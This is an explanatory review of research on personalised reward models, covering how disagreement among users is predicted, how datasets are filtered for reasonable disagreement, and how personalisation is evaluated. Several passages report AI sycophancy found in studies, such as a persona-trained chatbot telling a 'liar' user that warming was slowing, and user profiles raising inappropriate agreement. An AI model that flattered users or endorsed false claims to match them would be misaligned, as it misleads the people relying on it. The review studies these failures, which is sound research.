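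*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how similar language models' open-ended answers are, compared judges' scores with average human scores. The correlation was 0.305 across all examples, but only 0.103 on one subset of the examples that divided people most. For reward models, the correlation fell from 0.330 to about zero. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because when people disagree about a response, their average score depends heavily on who rated it and is hard for even an excellent judge to predict.

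### Reward models that predict a spread

An ordinary reward model gives each response one number, so it cannot distinguish a response that everyone finds acceptable from one that half of users love and half hate. A mean-variance reward model instead predicts the mean reward across people, μ, and the standard deviation, σ, which measures how much people's rewards vary.

Zhang and colleagues assume that people's rewards for a response follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The difference between a person's rewards for A and B then also follows a normal distribution, with

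mean = μ_A − μ_B

variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B.

Here ρ is the correlation between people's rewards for the two responses. It is high if the people who like A also tend to like B, as they would if A and B were two versions of the same joke.

The model turns the difference into a verdict. If the difference is between −0.5 and 0.5, the person calls the pair a tie. From 0.5 to 1.5, they slightly prefer A, and above 1.5 they significantly prefer A. The same thresholds with a minus sign apply to B.

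Suppose the mean difference is 0.2 in favour of A and ρ is zero. If both standard deviations are 1, the difference has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The threshold for significantly preferring A is then (1.5 − 0.2) / 1.41 = 0.92 standard deviations above the mean, and about 18% of people lie beyond it. If both standard deviations are 0.3, the same threshold is more than three standard deviations above the mean.

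| Predicted verdict | Both σ = 1 | Both σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 18% | 0.1% |
| A slightly better | 24% | 24% |
| Tie | 27% | 71% |
| B slightly better | 20% | 5% |
| B significantly better | 11% | Less than 0.01% |

An ordinary reward model with the same gap of 0.2 would predict a 55% chance of choosing A in both cases. This prediction would not distinguish the first pair, where both responses have strong supporters, from the second, where most people would be content with either response.

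Correlation can remove this disagreement. If both standard deviations are 1 but ρ is 0.9, the variance of the difference falls from 2 to 0.2, and only about 0.2% of people significantly prefer A. Two crude jokes may each divide an audience, but the people who enjoy one will usually enjoy the other, so a choice between them reveals little about who likes crude jokes.

During training, the researchers set ρ from the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. Training then adjusts the model's means and standard deviations until the predicted shares of the five verdicts are close to the annotators' actual shares. If two of four annotators significantly preferred A, one called the pair a tie and one slightly preferred B, the target shares are 50%, 25% and 25%, with zero for the other two verdicts.

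Siththaranjan and colleagues had proposed an earlier mean-variance model in 2023. It treats the two rewards as independent and learns only from which response each person chose, ignoring ties and the strength of preferences. The predicted probability of choosing A is

Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)],

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. If the means are equal, this probability is 50% whatever the standard deviations are. An evenly split pair therefore cannot by itself teach the model whether people care deeply or hardly at all. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by training on the strength of each preference.

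They also trained a five-class model on HelpSteer2's ratings to predict what share of people would give a response each score from 1 to 5. They measure how divisive a response is by multiplying the predicted share of ones by the predicted share of fives. If 30% of people would give a response 1 and 40% would give it 5, the product is 0.12. The product is zero if everyone would give the response 3, but also if half would give it 2 and half would give it 4, so this measure finds only extreme disagreement.

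### How well the predicted spread finds disagreement

Zhang and colleagues tested whether each model could identify pairs on which some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. For the mean-variance model, they calculated

|μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B)

for each pair, choosing the weight λ on 500 development examples. A lower value means that the model expects more disagreement. In the example with a mean difference of 0.2, a λ of 1 gives −1.8 when both standard deviations are 1 and −0.4 when both are 0.3. For ordinary reward models, they treated a small gap between the two rewards as a sign of disagreement.

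They scored these predictions by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen diverging pair as more disputed than a randomly chosen non-diverging pair. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Reward model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models, range | 0.400–0.494 | 0.481–0.489 |
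| Mean-variance, Siththaranjan and colleagues' training method | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean-variance, trained on strength of preference | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Five-class | Not tested | 0.648 |

All the ordinary models, including two large public ones, scored slightly worse than chance. They tended to predict bigger gaps on diverging pairs than on the rest. This makes sense if responses that strongly divide people also look very different from each other, as an answer and a refusal do.

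Predicting a spread did not make the models worse at predicting annotators' choices. On MultiPref, the new mean-variance model was correct 66.4% of the time, and the best ordinary model was correct 66.3% of the time. With the earlier training method, accuracy was only 53.3%.

Still, a detector with an AUROC of 0.648 is a weak filter. Suppose that 15% of pairs strongly divide people, and that the builder sets the detector to flag 20% of the other pairs. If the detector's scores for both groups follow bell curves of equal width, it will flag about 38% of the diverging pairs, and only a quarter of the pairs it flags will be diverging. That is better than the 15% in a random sample, but the detector still misses most of the diverging pairs.

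The scores are also imprecise. If the 500 test examples from each dataset contained the usual share of strongly diverging pairs, MultiPref had only about 55 to detect and HelpSteer2 about 75. The margin of error on each AUROC is then roughly 0.07 to 0.09, so the ranking of the better models could change on new data.

Another weakness is that the detector leaves out ρ, because setting ρ requires annotators' ties and a new pair has no annotators. Without ρ, the detector will flag the two crude jokes as disputed because each has a large standard deviation, even though few people would strongly prefer one to the other.

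Training such a model also requires a dataset in which several people judged each pair. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) continues this work on four datasets: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. PersonalLLM is the largest, with about 40,000 examples, but its disagreements come from simulated users, so success on it would be weaker evidence that a model can predict where real people differ.

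### From divisive responses to divisive prompts

To select prompts, a dataset builder has to turn the scores for each prompt's responses into a single score for the prompt. Zhang and colleagues did this for WildBench, a benchmark in which an LLM judge scores chatbots' answers to real users' requests. They wanted to remove divisive prompts, because a judge that always picks a winner penalises models whose approach is reasonable but differs from the winner's.

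They ran the five-class model on the five highest-ranked chatbots' responses to each prompt and averaged the five products of ones and fives. One response can dominate this average. If one chatbot's refusal has a product of 0.20 and the other four responses have products of 0.01, the prompt scores 0.048, nearly five times as much as if all five had products of 0.01.

The researchers read the 50 prompts with the highest scores. On 21 of them (42%), some chatbots complied and others refused, and the WildBench judge preferred the complying response in all 21. Another eight (16%) were underspecified. On six of those eight, a chatbot asked the user for clarification, and the judge preferred a different response in five.

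Finding 29 such prompts among 50 suggests that the method detects something real. But the paper gives no comparable count for randomly chosen prompts, so it does not show how much better the ranking is than random selection.

Some of the most divisive prompts would also fail the reasonable-disagreement test. One of the top three asked for the value of an integral in a linked image. One chatbot claimed to read the integral and solved it, while another replied that it could not view images and needed the user to type out the integral. If neither could open the link, the first had made up the integral. People who missed this might score its answer very differently from people who noticed, but error would be the cause of their disagreement.

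Conversely, the three least divisive prompts would all pass the test. Two were about how governments could encourage walkable cities and how mining engineers could move into renewable energy. In the third, a 20-year-old who hated his university course asked for help, including with his fear of telling his strict father. People could want very different advice about that. The chatbots' answers probably scored low on divisiveness because they were similar and inoffensive. In the examples Zhang and colleagues print, two chatbots both open with sympathy and then list steps to take.

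People would probably disagree more about a pair in which one response urges the student to leave and the other urges him to finish his degree.

Researchers have also tried to predict disagreement from the text alone. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested six features of texts that both human coders and language models had labelled, comparing texts from the same research paper. Only length had a statistically significant effect, and only for people, who disagreed more about longer texts. The study concludes that the evidence on general predictors is inconclusive, and conjectures that predicting ambiguity requires attention to the boundaries between the categories in each task. If so, detailed criteria like those of Ryan and colleagues would suit a preference dataset better than a general measure of difficulty.

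### Describing the person who would disagree

Persona inference describes a possible dissenter instead of producing a score. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model a prompt and two responses and asks for a persona, a one-sentence description of a user who would prefer a specified one of the two. It then swaps the responses and asks again, which yields a persona for the response that people rejected.

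In one example, a user asks whether brownies would be suitable for a school cake sale. The chosen response says they would be a great contribution. The rejected one also says yes, but adds that the user may need to package them individually. The model describes someone who would prefer the first response as valuing simplicity, and someone who would prefer the second as a practical person who wants logistical details. Both people are easy to imagine, so the pair is personalisable.

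Persona inference is a version of the reasonable-disagreement test that describes a person who could prefer the other response. A labeller that answers "yes" only asserts that a reasonable person could prefer it. The builder can read the description and judge whether the person is reasonable. The description also gives a possible reason for the disagreement, which could help the builder separate differences in content from differences in presentation.

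Persona inference could also reveal disagreement that the five judges miss. If all five preferred documentaries to science fiction for a prompt asking for films like Factorio, a model could still describe a player who enjoys the game's alien planet setting and would choose science fiction.

Balepur and colleagues checked the personas by giving them to GPT-4o and asking which response such a user would prefer. A persona counted as accurate if GPT-4o picked the intended response. The personas from Llama 3.1 405B were 91% accurate, and those for rejected responses were only six percentage points less accurate than those for chosen ones. GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with those of three doctoral students 90% of the time.

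The students also rated 80 personas themselves. They found those for chosen and rejected responses similarly plausible, but thought slightly fewer users would fit the personas for rejected responses. These are three people's guesses about how common a preference is, not counts of real users.

The high accuracy makes the method hard to use as a filter. If a model can produce an accurate persona for either response in nearly every pair, finding a persona does not separate disputed pairs from the rest. The accuracy check shows only that the persona explains the choice, and an unreasonable persona can do that too. For example, "The user prefers wrong answers" would accurately explain why someone chose 5 as the answer to 2+2.

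To avoid this danger, Balepur and colleagues removed many unsafe or poor responses before they began. They kept only the responses labelled safe in BeaverTails, a dataset about potentially harmful requests, and only the answers with at least ten upvotes in a collection from Reddit. They explain that without this step, the personas would include people who are unethical or like to mislead others. They also barred the model from copying phrases from the prompt or responses, because a persona such as "a user who wants to hear about packaging brownies" explains the choice without revealing a broader preference.

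Training a chatbot to follow personas can cause harm. Balepur and colleagues trained such a model and asked it whether global warming was increasing every year. For a user described as "factual" and fond of specific sources, it cited an American government agency. For a user described as a liar who wanted to mislead others, it claimed that the rate of warming had been falling, which the researchers call sycophancy.

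Irrelevant personas cause a milder problem. When the same model wrote memory aids for difficult words, it connected "venality" with "venom curry" for a user who enjoyed curry. In a dataset, a similar persona could make almost any pair of responses look personalisable, because some user could always have an unrelated taste that one response happens to match.

A builder would therefore need to check each persona before using it to keep a pair. The persona's preference should not depend on a factual error or a wish to deceive, the trait should be relevant to the request, and enough users should share the trait to matter. "The user distrusts health authorities" fails the first check for a response that blames vaccines for autism, though it passes the other two. "The user wants reassurance before the evidence" could pass all three for an accurate response that opens gently.

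Even a persona that passes all these checks is only a hypothesis. Balepur and colleagues note that a user who prefers "Pizza!" to "Go eat steak" may want a vegetarian option, an enthusiastic tone or a shorter answer. The builder still has to show the two responses to real users to find out whether such people exist in useful numbers.

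## What the selection does to data and models

Dataset builders select disputed prompts so that a personalised reward model has real differences between users to learn. They can check the selection by measuring how well a pooled reward model, which treats all users alike, predicts users' choices on the prompts they kept. If the pooled model is usually right, users still agree on many of those prompts.

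### The best a pooled model can do

Let p be the share of users who choose response A from a pair. A pooled model has to make the same prediction for everyone. If it predicts A, it is right for a share p of users, and if it predicts B, it is right for 1 − p. Its best possible accuracy on the pair is therefore max(p, 1 − p), the majority share. Over n pairs, the best possible accuracy is the mean majority share:

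[max(p₁, 1 − p₁) + … + max(pₙ, 1 − pₙ)] / n.

If three pairs split 50/50, 70/30 and 95/5, no pooled model can average more than 72%, except by luck on a small test.

The bound also implies that if a pooled model is right 71% of the time in the long run, the mean majority share must be at least 71%. But very different datasets can have that mean. Users might split 71/29 on every pair, so that two random users would differ 41% of the time. Or they might be unanimous on 42% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, so that two random users would differ 29% of the time. A model could learn about individual users from every pair in the first dataset, but from only 58% of the pairs in the second.

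These shares describe recorded choices, which include mistakes. If people mark the response they like less 20% of the time, a real split of 85/15 appears in the data as 71/29, and even a model that predicted every user's real preference would match only 80% of the recorded choices.

### Pooled and personalised models on PersonalRewardBench

Ryan and colleagues trained pooled reward models from Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They also trained versions whose input included a persona, a short description of the user that a language model had written from the user's earlier choices. For some of these versions, the input also included examples of those choices.

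| Model | Accuracy, Chatbot Arena | Accuracy, PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge without information about the user (Llama 70B) | 57% | 54% |
| The same judge with examples of the user's choices | 62% | 58% |
| Three earlier kinds of personalised reward model | 54–61% | 54–58% |
| Pooled reward models | 68–71% | 62–64% |
| The pooled design with personas added | 67–72% | 61–64% |

The pooled results suggest that considerable consensus remains after filtering, especially in the Arena data. They also show that disagreement among LLM judges is a poor sign of disagreement among users. The last filter removed every pair on which five judges agreed, yet a model trained on people's choices could still predict which response people preferred in many of the remaining pairs. The filter also partly explains Llama 70B's low score as a judge, because Llama 70B was one of the five judges and the filter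 removed easy pairs that it would have got right.

Adding personas made little difference to the accuracy of the trained reward models. On Arena, accuracy rose from 71.5% to 72.2%, which amounts to two more correct predictions if the test set had 284 pairs, as the percentages suggest. On PRISM, the best model with personas scored slightly lower than the best pooled model. The 95% margin of error is about five percentage points on Arena and nearly two on PRISM.

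But this is a weak test of personalisation. Only 18% of the Arena training examples and 59% of the PRISM ones came with a persona, because the users behind the rest had too little data. The personas may also have been too general. PRISM participants wrote down what they wanted from a chatbot, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each persona strongly matched a participant's statement. Personas from the largest model matched their own user's statement 56% of the time and a random user's statement about 47% of the time.

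The LLM judge gained more from information about the user, but part of that gain may not be personalisation. A judge that starts near chance could use anyone's choices to learn what people generally like. Showing it examples from a different user would separate the two effects.

The high pooled scores do not prove that the wider population agrees, either, because each prompt's author also judged the responses, and a prompt can reveal its author's tastes. Half of all users might want a religious reply to a message about grief, but someone who asks "How should I pray for my mother?" almost certainly does. A pooled model can learn this preference from the wording. In the bound, p is therefore the share among people who would write that particular prompt.

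Ryan and colleagues also trained the pooled models on a larger dataset, the unfiltered Arena and PRISM data, which included earlier choices by the test users but didn't link those choices to a user. The bound holds however a pooled model is trained, but the larger training set makes the comparison with the three earlier personalised models unfair. It also means that the results can't be used to judge whether filtered data produces a better model.

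### Training with and without the filter

No published study seems to have trained the same model with and without the reasonable-disagreement filter. The nearest comparison is in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026), which trained models to write summaries of users' preferences. When trained on about a tenth of the full dataset, models did better with selected data than with a random sample, particularly on tasks with complex or implicit preferences. But the selection used a different criterion, and the method also changed how some of the training examples were written, so the benefit may not come from selection.

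A direct test would train models on three sets of pairs from the same users: all their pairs, the pairs that pass the filter, and a random sample as large as the filtered set. Without the random sample, a model trained on the filtered pairs might do worse only because it had less data. Researchers would also need to test each model on both disputed and undisputed pairs, since a model could get better at predicting tastes while getting worse at recognising a wrong answer.

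### Gains and losses when users disagree

*When Personalization Meets Reality* compared eight ways to predict individual preferences on three datasets with different amounts of disagreement. In each dataset, several users judged the same pairs, so the study could calculate how often each user sided with the majority. The average across users, called the mean majority share, is the highest accuracy a pooled model can achieve.

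| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Pairs with any disagreement | How often each user sided with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Six simulated users with opposing preferences | 100% | 51–59% |
| TL;DR | Five people comparing summaries of Reddit posts | 49% | 81–87% |
| PersonalLLM | Eight reward models standing in for users | 87% | 33–93% |

Personalisation helped most on P-SOUPS, where a pooled model can do little better than chance, and least on TL;DR, where a pooled model can exceed 80% accuracy. The gap between the best and worst methods reached 36% when users strongly disagreed. In PersonalLLM, the pooled model did not capture the preferences of the one user who usually opposed the majority, but training a separate model for each user did.

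These results support selecting disputed pairs, but most of the evidence comes from simulated users, who are perfectly consistent. The separate models also had far more data than a real user supplies. For new users, the study tested 30 to 300 pairs per user, while Ryan and colleagues consider 5 to 15 typical.

The same study also took a reward model that already performed well on safety and reasoning, trained it further on one user's choices, and tested it on RewardBench, a public set of response pairs in which one response is agreed to be better. Performance on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%. The losses were large after training on P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM but small after training on TL;DR.

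If a builder keeps only pairs on which either choice is reasonable, the data won't train a model to prefer correct or safe responses, and further training could weaken what it learned before. The study did not test whether this explains the pattern, and the two synthetic datasets differ from TL;DR in other ways. As a precaution, a builder can train the shared part of a reward model on all the pairs and use only the disputed ones to learn what is specific to each user.

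### What returning PRISM participants preferred

Real users gave a more modest verdict on personalisation. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited PRISM participants back two years after the original study. The 530 who returned talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters;
- the same model trained further on everyone's PRISM choices;
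- a version trained on the same choices that also learned a representation of each user;
- a Llama model without this training, whose instructions described the user.

After seeing one response from each, participants chose the personalised trained model 31.8% of the time, the pooled one 28.5%, the ordinary model 22.0% and the one with a description 17.7%. After whole conversations, they rated the personalised trained model 5.8 points above the ordinary one on a 100-point scale, and the pooled model 4.3 points above it. The pooled model therefore achieved three quarters of the improvement without personalisation. The remaining 1.5-point difference was statistically significant, but the two trained models did not differ significantly in how often participants ranked them first.

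The small gap could mean that people largely want the same things. Kirk and colleagues point out that it could also mean the pooled model had learned which answers suit which prompts, especially if participants returned to their old subjects. They did not test whether training only on disputed pairs would widen the gap. The poor result for written descriptions was largely due to shorter responses and may not apply to stronger models.

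Both trained models were also more sycophantic than the other two, by half a point on a ten-point scale scored by another language model. Among responses of similar length, participants' ratings rose by about 2.3 points with each extra point of sycophancy. One of the trained models was the pooled model, so filtering out undisputed pairs would not by itself remove the sycophancy.

The study also tested whether GPT-4o could simulate each participant by reading the same four conversations and picking that person's favourite. It succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Kirk and colleagues also predicted participants' rankings from their own ratings, which identified the favourite 69% of the time. The simulation still put the four models in nearly the right order overall, so simulated users may be adequate for comparing models on average but poor evidence about individuals.

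### Losing a good prompt and keeping a bad one

Rejecting a good prompt does the most harm when a user has few others. Ryan and colleagues used Llama 70B to judge Arena pairs and found that accuracy rose by about 0.8 percentage points with each additional pair from the user. If that rate applied to someone with ten good pairs, losing three would lower accuracy by about 2.4 points.

The harm from keeping a bad prompt depends on why it is bad. A preference pair on "What is 2+2?" only wastes space, but one on whether vaccines cause autism can train a model to be sycophantic. A personalised model might then be sycophantic on other subjects too, for example by repeating back what a user who distrusts doctors already believes about cancer treatment.

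Since these mistakes have different costs, a builder should not use the same threshold for every prompt. Let q be the probability that a prompt is personalisable, b the benefit of keeping it if it is, and c the cost of keeping it if it is not. The builder should keep the prompt when qb > (1 − q)c, which means when

q > c / (b + c).

If the only downside is wasted space, and it counts for a quarter as much as the benefit, the threshold is 20%. If the prompt involves a medical claim and the possible harm counts for four times as much as the benefit, the threshold is 80%. The builder has to choose these values, and the labeller has to give probabilities that prove reliable when people check them.

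*When Personalization Misleads* (2026) gives some evidence that information about a user can distort a model's factual answers. It attributes the errors to overlap between the model's internal representations of the user and of the facts, which pushes answers towards what suits the user. These errors occur when a chatbot uses personal information, so careful selection of training data may not prevent them.

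### Classifying claims before personalising

A builder can find the dangerous prompts by classifying the claims users make. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use seven labels in their work on sycophancy. The examples in the table are new.

| Label | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Accurate and well supported | Smoking raises the risk of cancer. |
| Partially valid | Partly true, but missing an important qualification | Antibiotics cure infections. |
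| Invalid | Refuted by the evidence | Vaccines cause autism. |
| Unsupported | A factual claim without adequate evidence | This herbal tea prevents migraines. |
| Contested | Substantive evidence or expert disagreement on both sides | Volcanoes helped to kill the dinosaurs. |
| Religious or value-based | Grounded in faith, values or a moral framework | Eating meat is wrong. |
| Unverifiable | A personal experience that others cannot establish | My manager makes me feel stupid. |

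Unlike the single label "not personalisable", these labels separate moral claims from factual errors. A dataset builder could keep prompts with contested or value-based claims and reject pairs in which one response endorses an invalid claim. Many prompts, such as a request for a poem, contain no claim, so the labels can supplement the reasonable-disagreement test but not replace it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also used the labels to test whether people prefer responses that agree with them. They graded responses from Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment and HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful response. In HH-RLHF, the preferred response was more agreeable than the other in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three datasets, the two responses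 were most often equally agreeable.

The averages obscure a difference between types of claim that matters for selection. In Arena, the gap was 14.2 points when the user made a valid factual claim, where agreement was appropriate, and 23.4 points when the user made an invalid claim about morality or relationships. For the same kind of invalid claim, the gap in Community Alignment was −2.3 points. Some of these groups may contain little more than 100 pairs, so the individual figures are imprecise.

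The gap was 19.6 points for contested moral claims in Arena, the prompts that the reasonable-disagreement test is meant to keep. A user who writes "Zoos are cruel" and chooses the response that agrees reveals something about their values, but a reward model trained on the choice may learn only that this user likes agreement. Filtering out factual errors does not remove such pairs. A builder can reduce the problem by preferring prompts that don't state a position, such as "Are zoos cruel?"

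A second experiment tested whether information about the user makes a chatbot more likely to agree inappropriately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to get a model to agree, each aimed at a particular fictional user. They gave the messages to 14 models, with and without a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The rate rose for every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini).

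A profile of a different person made little difference, which suggests that the effect came from the match between the profile and the message. Placing a long conversation between the profile and the message weakened the effect. The messages were meant to provoke sycophancy, so the figures do not measure how often it occurs in ordinary use. The experiment also did not involve training on selected prompts. It does give developers who personalise only some questions a reason to withhold the profile when the user's claim needs correcting.

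### Personalising when nothing calls for it

Several recent tests measure what happens when chatbots use personal information without a good reason. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) has 1,700 questions for 20 users with long conversation histories. Some questions have nothing to do with the user's interests, some invite the chatbot to endorse a mistake, and others test whether it keeps returning to the same personal details. Adding a memory system lowered overall scores by 26% to 61%.

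On wholly unrelated questions, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from nearly 100% without memory to 78% with a simple system that retrieved old messages, and to between 38% and 48% with three more elaborate systems. This comparison exaggerates the harm done by memory, because a chatbot without memory has no personal details to misuse. But the memory systems also lowered the score for resisting false statements from 81% to between 38% and 44%, on a test that a chatbot without memory can fail.

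Hu and colleagues found that the systems retrieved memories even when none was relevant. A check on the prompt could prevent some of this by switching memory off for questions such as "What is the boiling point of water?" In their tests, filtering memories after retrieval helped only partly and often made the chatbot worse at using the memories it needed.

Judging the prompt alone isn't enough, because some facts about the user may be irrelevant even when the prompt is personalisable. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) sorts a user's preferences into three classes for each request. A liking for blue should have no influence on a reading list, a liking for spicy food can improve a restaurant recommendation, and a vegetarian diet must rule out a steak. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) labels each preference as one to apply or suppress, depending on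 the request and on who will receive the answer.

Even when personalisation is appropriate, a model can do it badly. *Personalized Reasoning* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) had 21 models question simulated users about their preferences before answering. In 29% of cases, the answers suited the user less well than generic ones. The models asked only 1.4 questions on average, although they had five turns. Accuracy fell by 3.5% on mathematics and rose by 3.1% on social reasoning.

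An example from Li and colleagues suggests another reason for such failures. A user, Alice, may want technical terms when she studies for a medical exam but plain language in an emergency. A model that learned her preference from the first situation would serve her badly in the second, even though both prompts are personalisable. Preference datasets therefore need to preserve the context of each choice, and each user's pairs should cover more than one kind of situation.

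### Asking for comparisons in a chat product

A chat service that used the filter as Ryan and colleagues suggest would check each prompt before asking for a comparison. It would answer a currency conversion without asking for one, but for a request to plan a weekend in Lisbon, it might offer a packed itinerary and a relaxed one, then ask which the user prefers.

Checking prompts first would mean asking users for fewer unhelpful comparisons. If 30% of prompts are personalisable, a labeller that correctly classifies 83% of both personalisable and other prompts would raise the number of useful comparisons per hundred from 30 to 68. Missing some good prompts matters less here than in an old dataset, because a regular user will soon write another. The service should therefore prefer a cautious labeller and also check that the two responses differ enough to be worth comparing.

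The check should also account for the data the service already has on each user, because a prompt may divide users in general while one user's choice is easy to predict. If someone has picked the relaxed itinerary nine times, a tenth comparison will reveal little. *UXBench Pro* (2026) found that personalisation helps most when a good response depends on the user and the conversation has not yet shown how. Those are also the best times to ask the user to compare responses.

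Users seem to find this kind of question acceptable. In *PRISM-X*, participants rated the acceptability of methods that rely on their explicit judgments at 74 out of 100 on average, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics or chat history. They were most comfortable with rating responses and stating their preferences directly. For a simple preference such as length, a single question or a setting may work better than a series of comparisons.

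A service that asks users to compare responses only on prompts its labeller accepts will never collect evidence that the labeller wrongly rejected others. It can avoid this by also asking for comparisons on a small random sample of rejected prompts. But when the responses differ on a fact, it should not assume that the one the user prefers is correct.

### Who decides which views are reasonable

Applying the reasonable-disagreement test requires deciding whose disagreement counts. Ryan and colleagues leave "reasonable" undefined, so in practice this depends on how GPT-4o-mini applies their examples. Take the prompt "Should women be allowed to become priests?" A secular labeller might think the answer is obvious and reject the prompt, although many Catholics would answer differently. The dataset would then lose evidence about those users, and a chatbot that relied on a pooled model for this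 question would give them the majority's answer.

One reply is that somebody has to decide anyway. A builder who keeps every prompt leaves the matter to the majority if the reward model is pooled, and to each user's existing beliefs if it is personalised. Excluding a prompt from the dataset also doesn't stop users from asking it. This reply is a good defence of excluding claims that the evidence has refuted, but it is weaker for moral questions, where a builder who calls one side unreasonable may just be taking the other side.

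The builder can avoid many of these decisions by treating facts and values differently. For the question about priests, the builder can keep the prompt without deciding which views are reasonable, and use pairs of responses that each present both sides but differ in style. The chatbot can then learn how each user likes such questions explained without learning to argue for the user's position. The builder still has to judge factual claims, but critics can check those judgments against the evidence.

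People will still disagree about some cases, including whether a question is about facts or values. In Li and colleagues' check of which user attributes matter for a task, three annotators agreed only moderately (kappa 0.463). A dataset builder can publish the criteria, have people from different communities label the hard cases, and keep every pair with its label, including the rejected pairs. Other researchers could then apply a stricter or looser standard to the same data.

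An alternative is to let users decide. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* does this for personal memories, using users' own choices instead of a fixed rule to learn when and how a memory should shape a reply. This is sensible for questions of manner, since users know best whether a reminder of their holiday is welcome, but it does not work for facts, because people sometimes choose the response that flatters them.

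Ryan and colleagues recommend that developers make personalised models transparent to their users and pair them with a system that checks responses against strict ethical guidelines. Such a system could catch harmful answers that the model learned partly because of the filter. But its developers would also have to decide which answers are acceptable, so the same objection would apply to it as to the filter.
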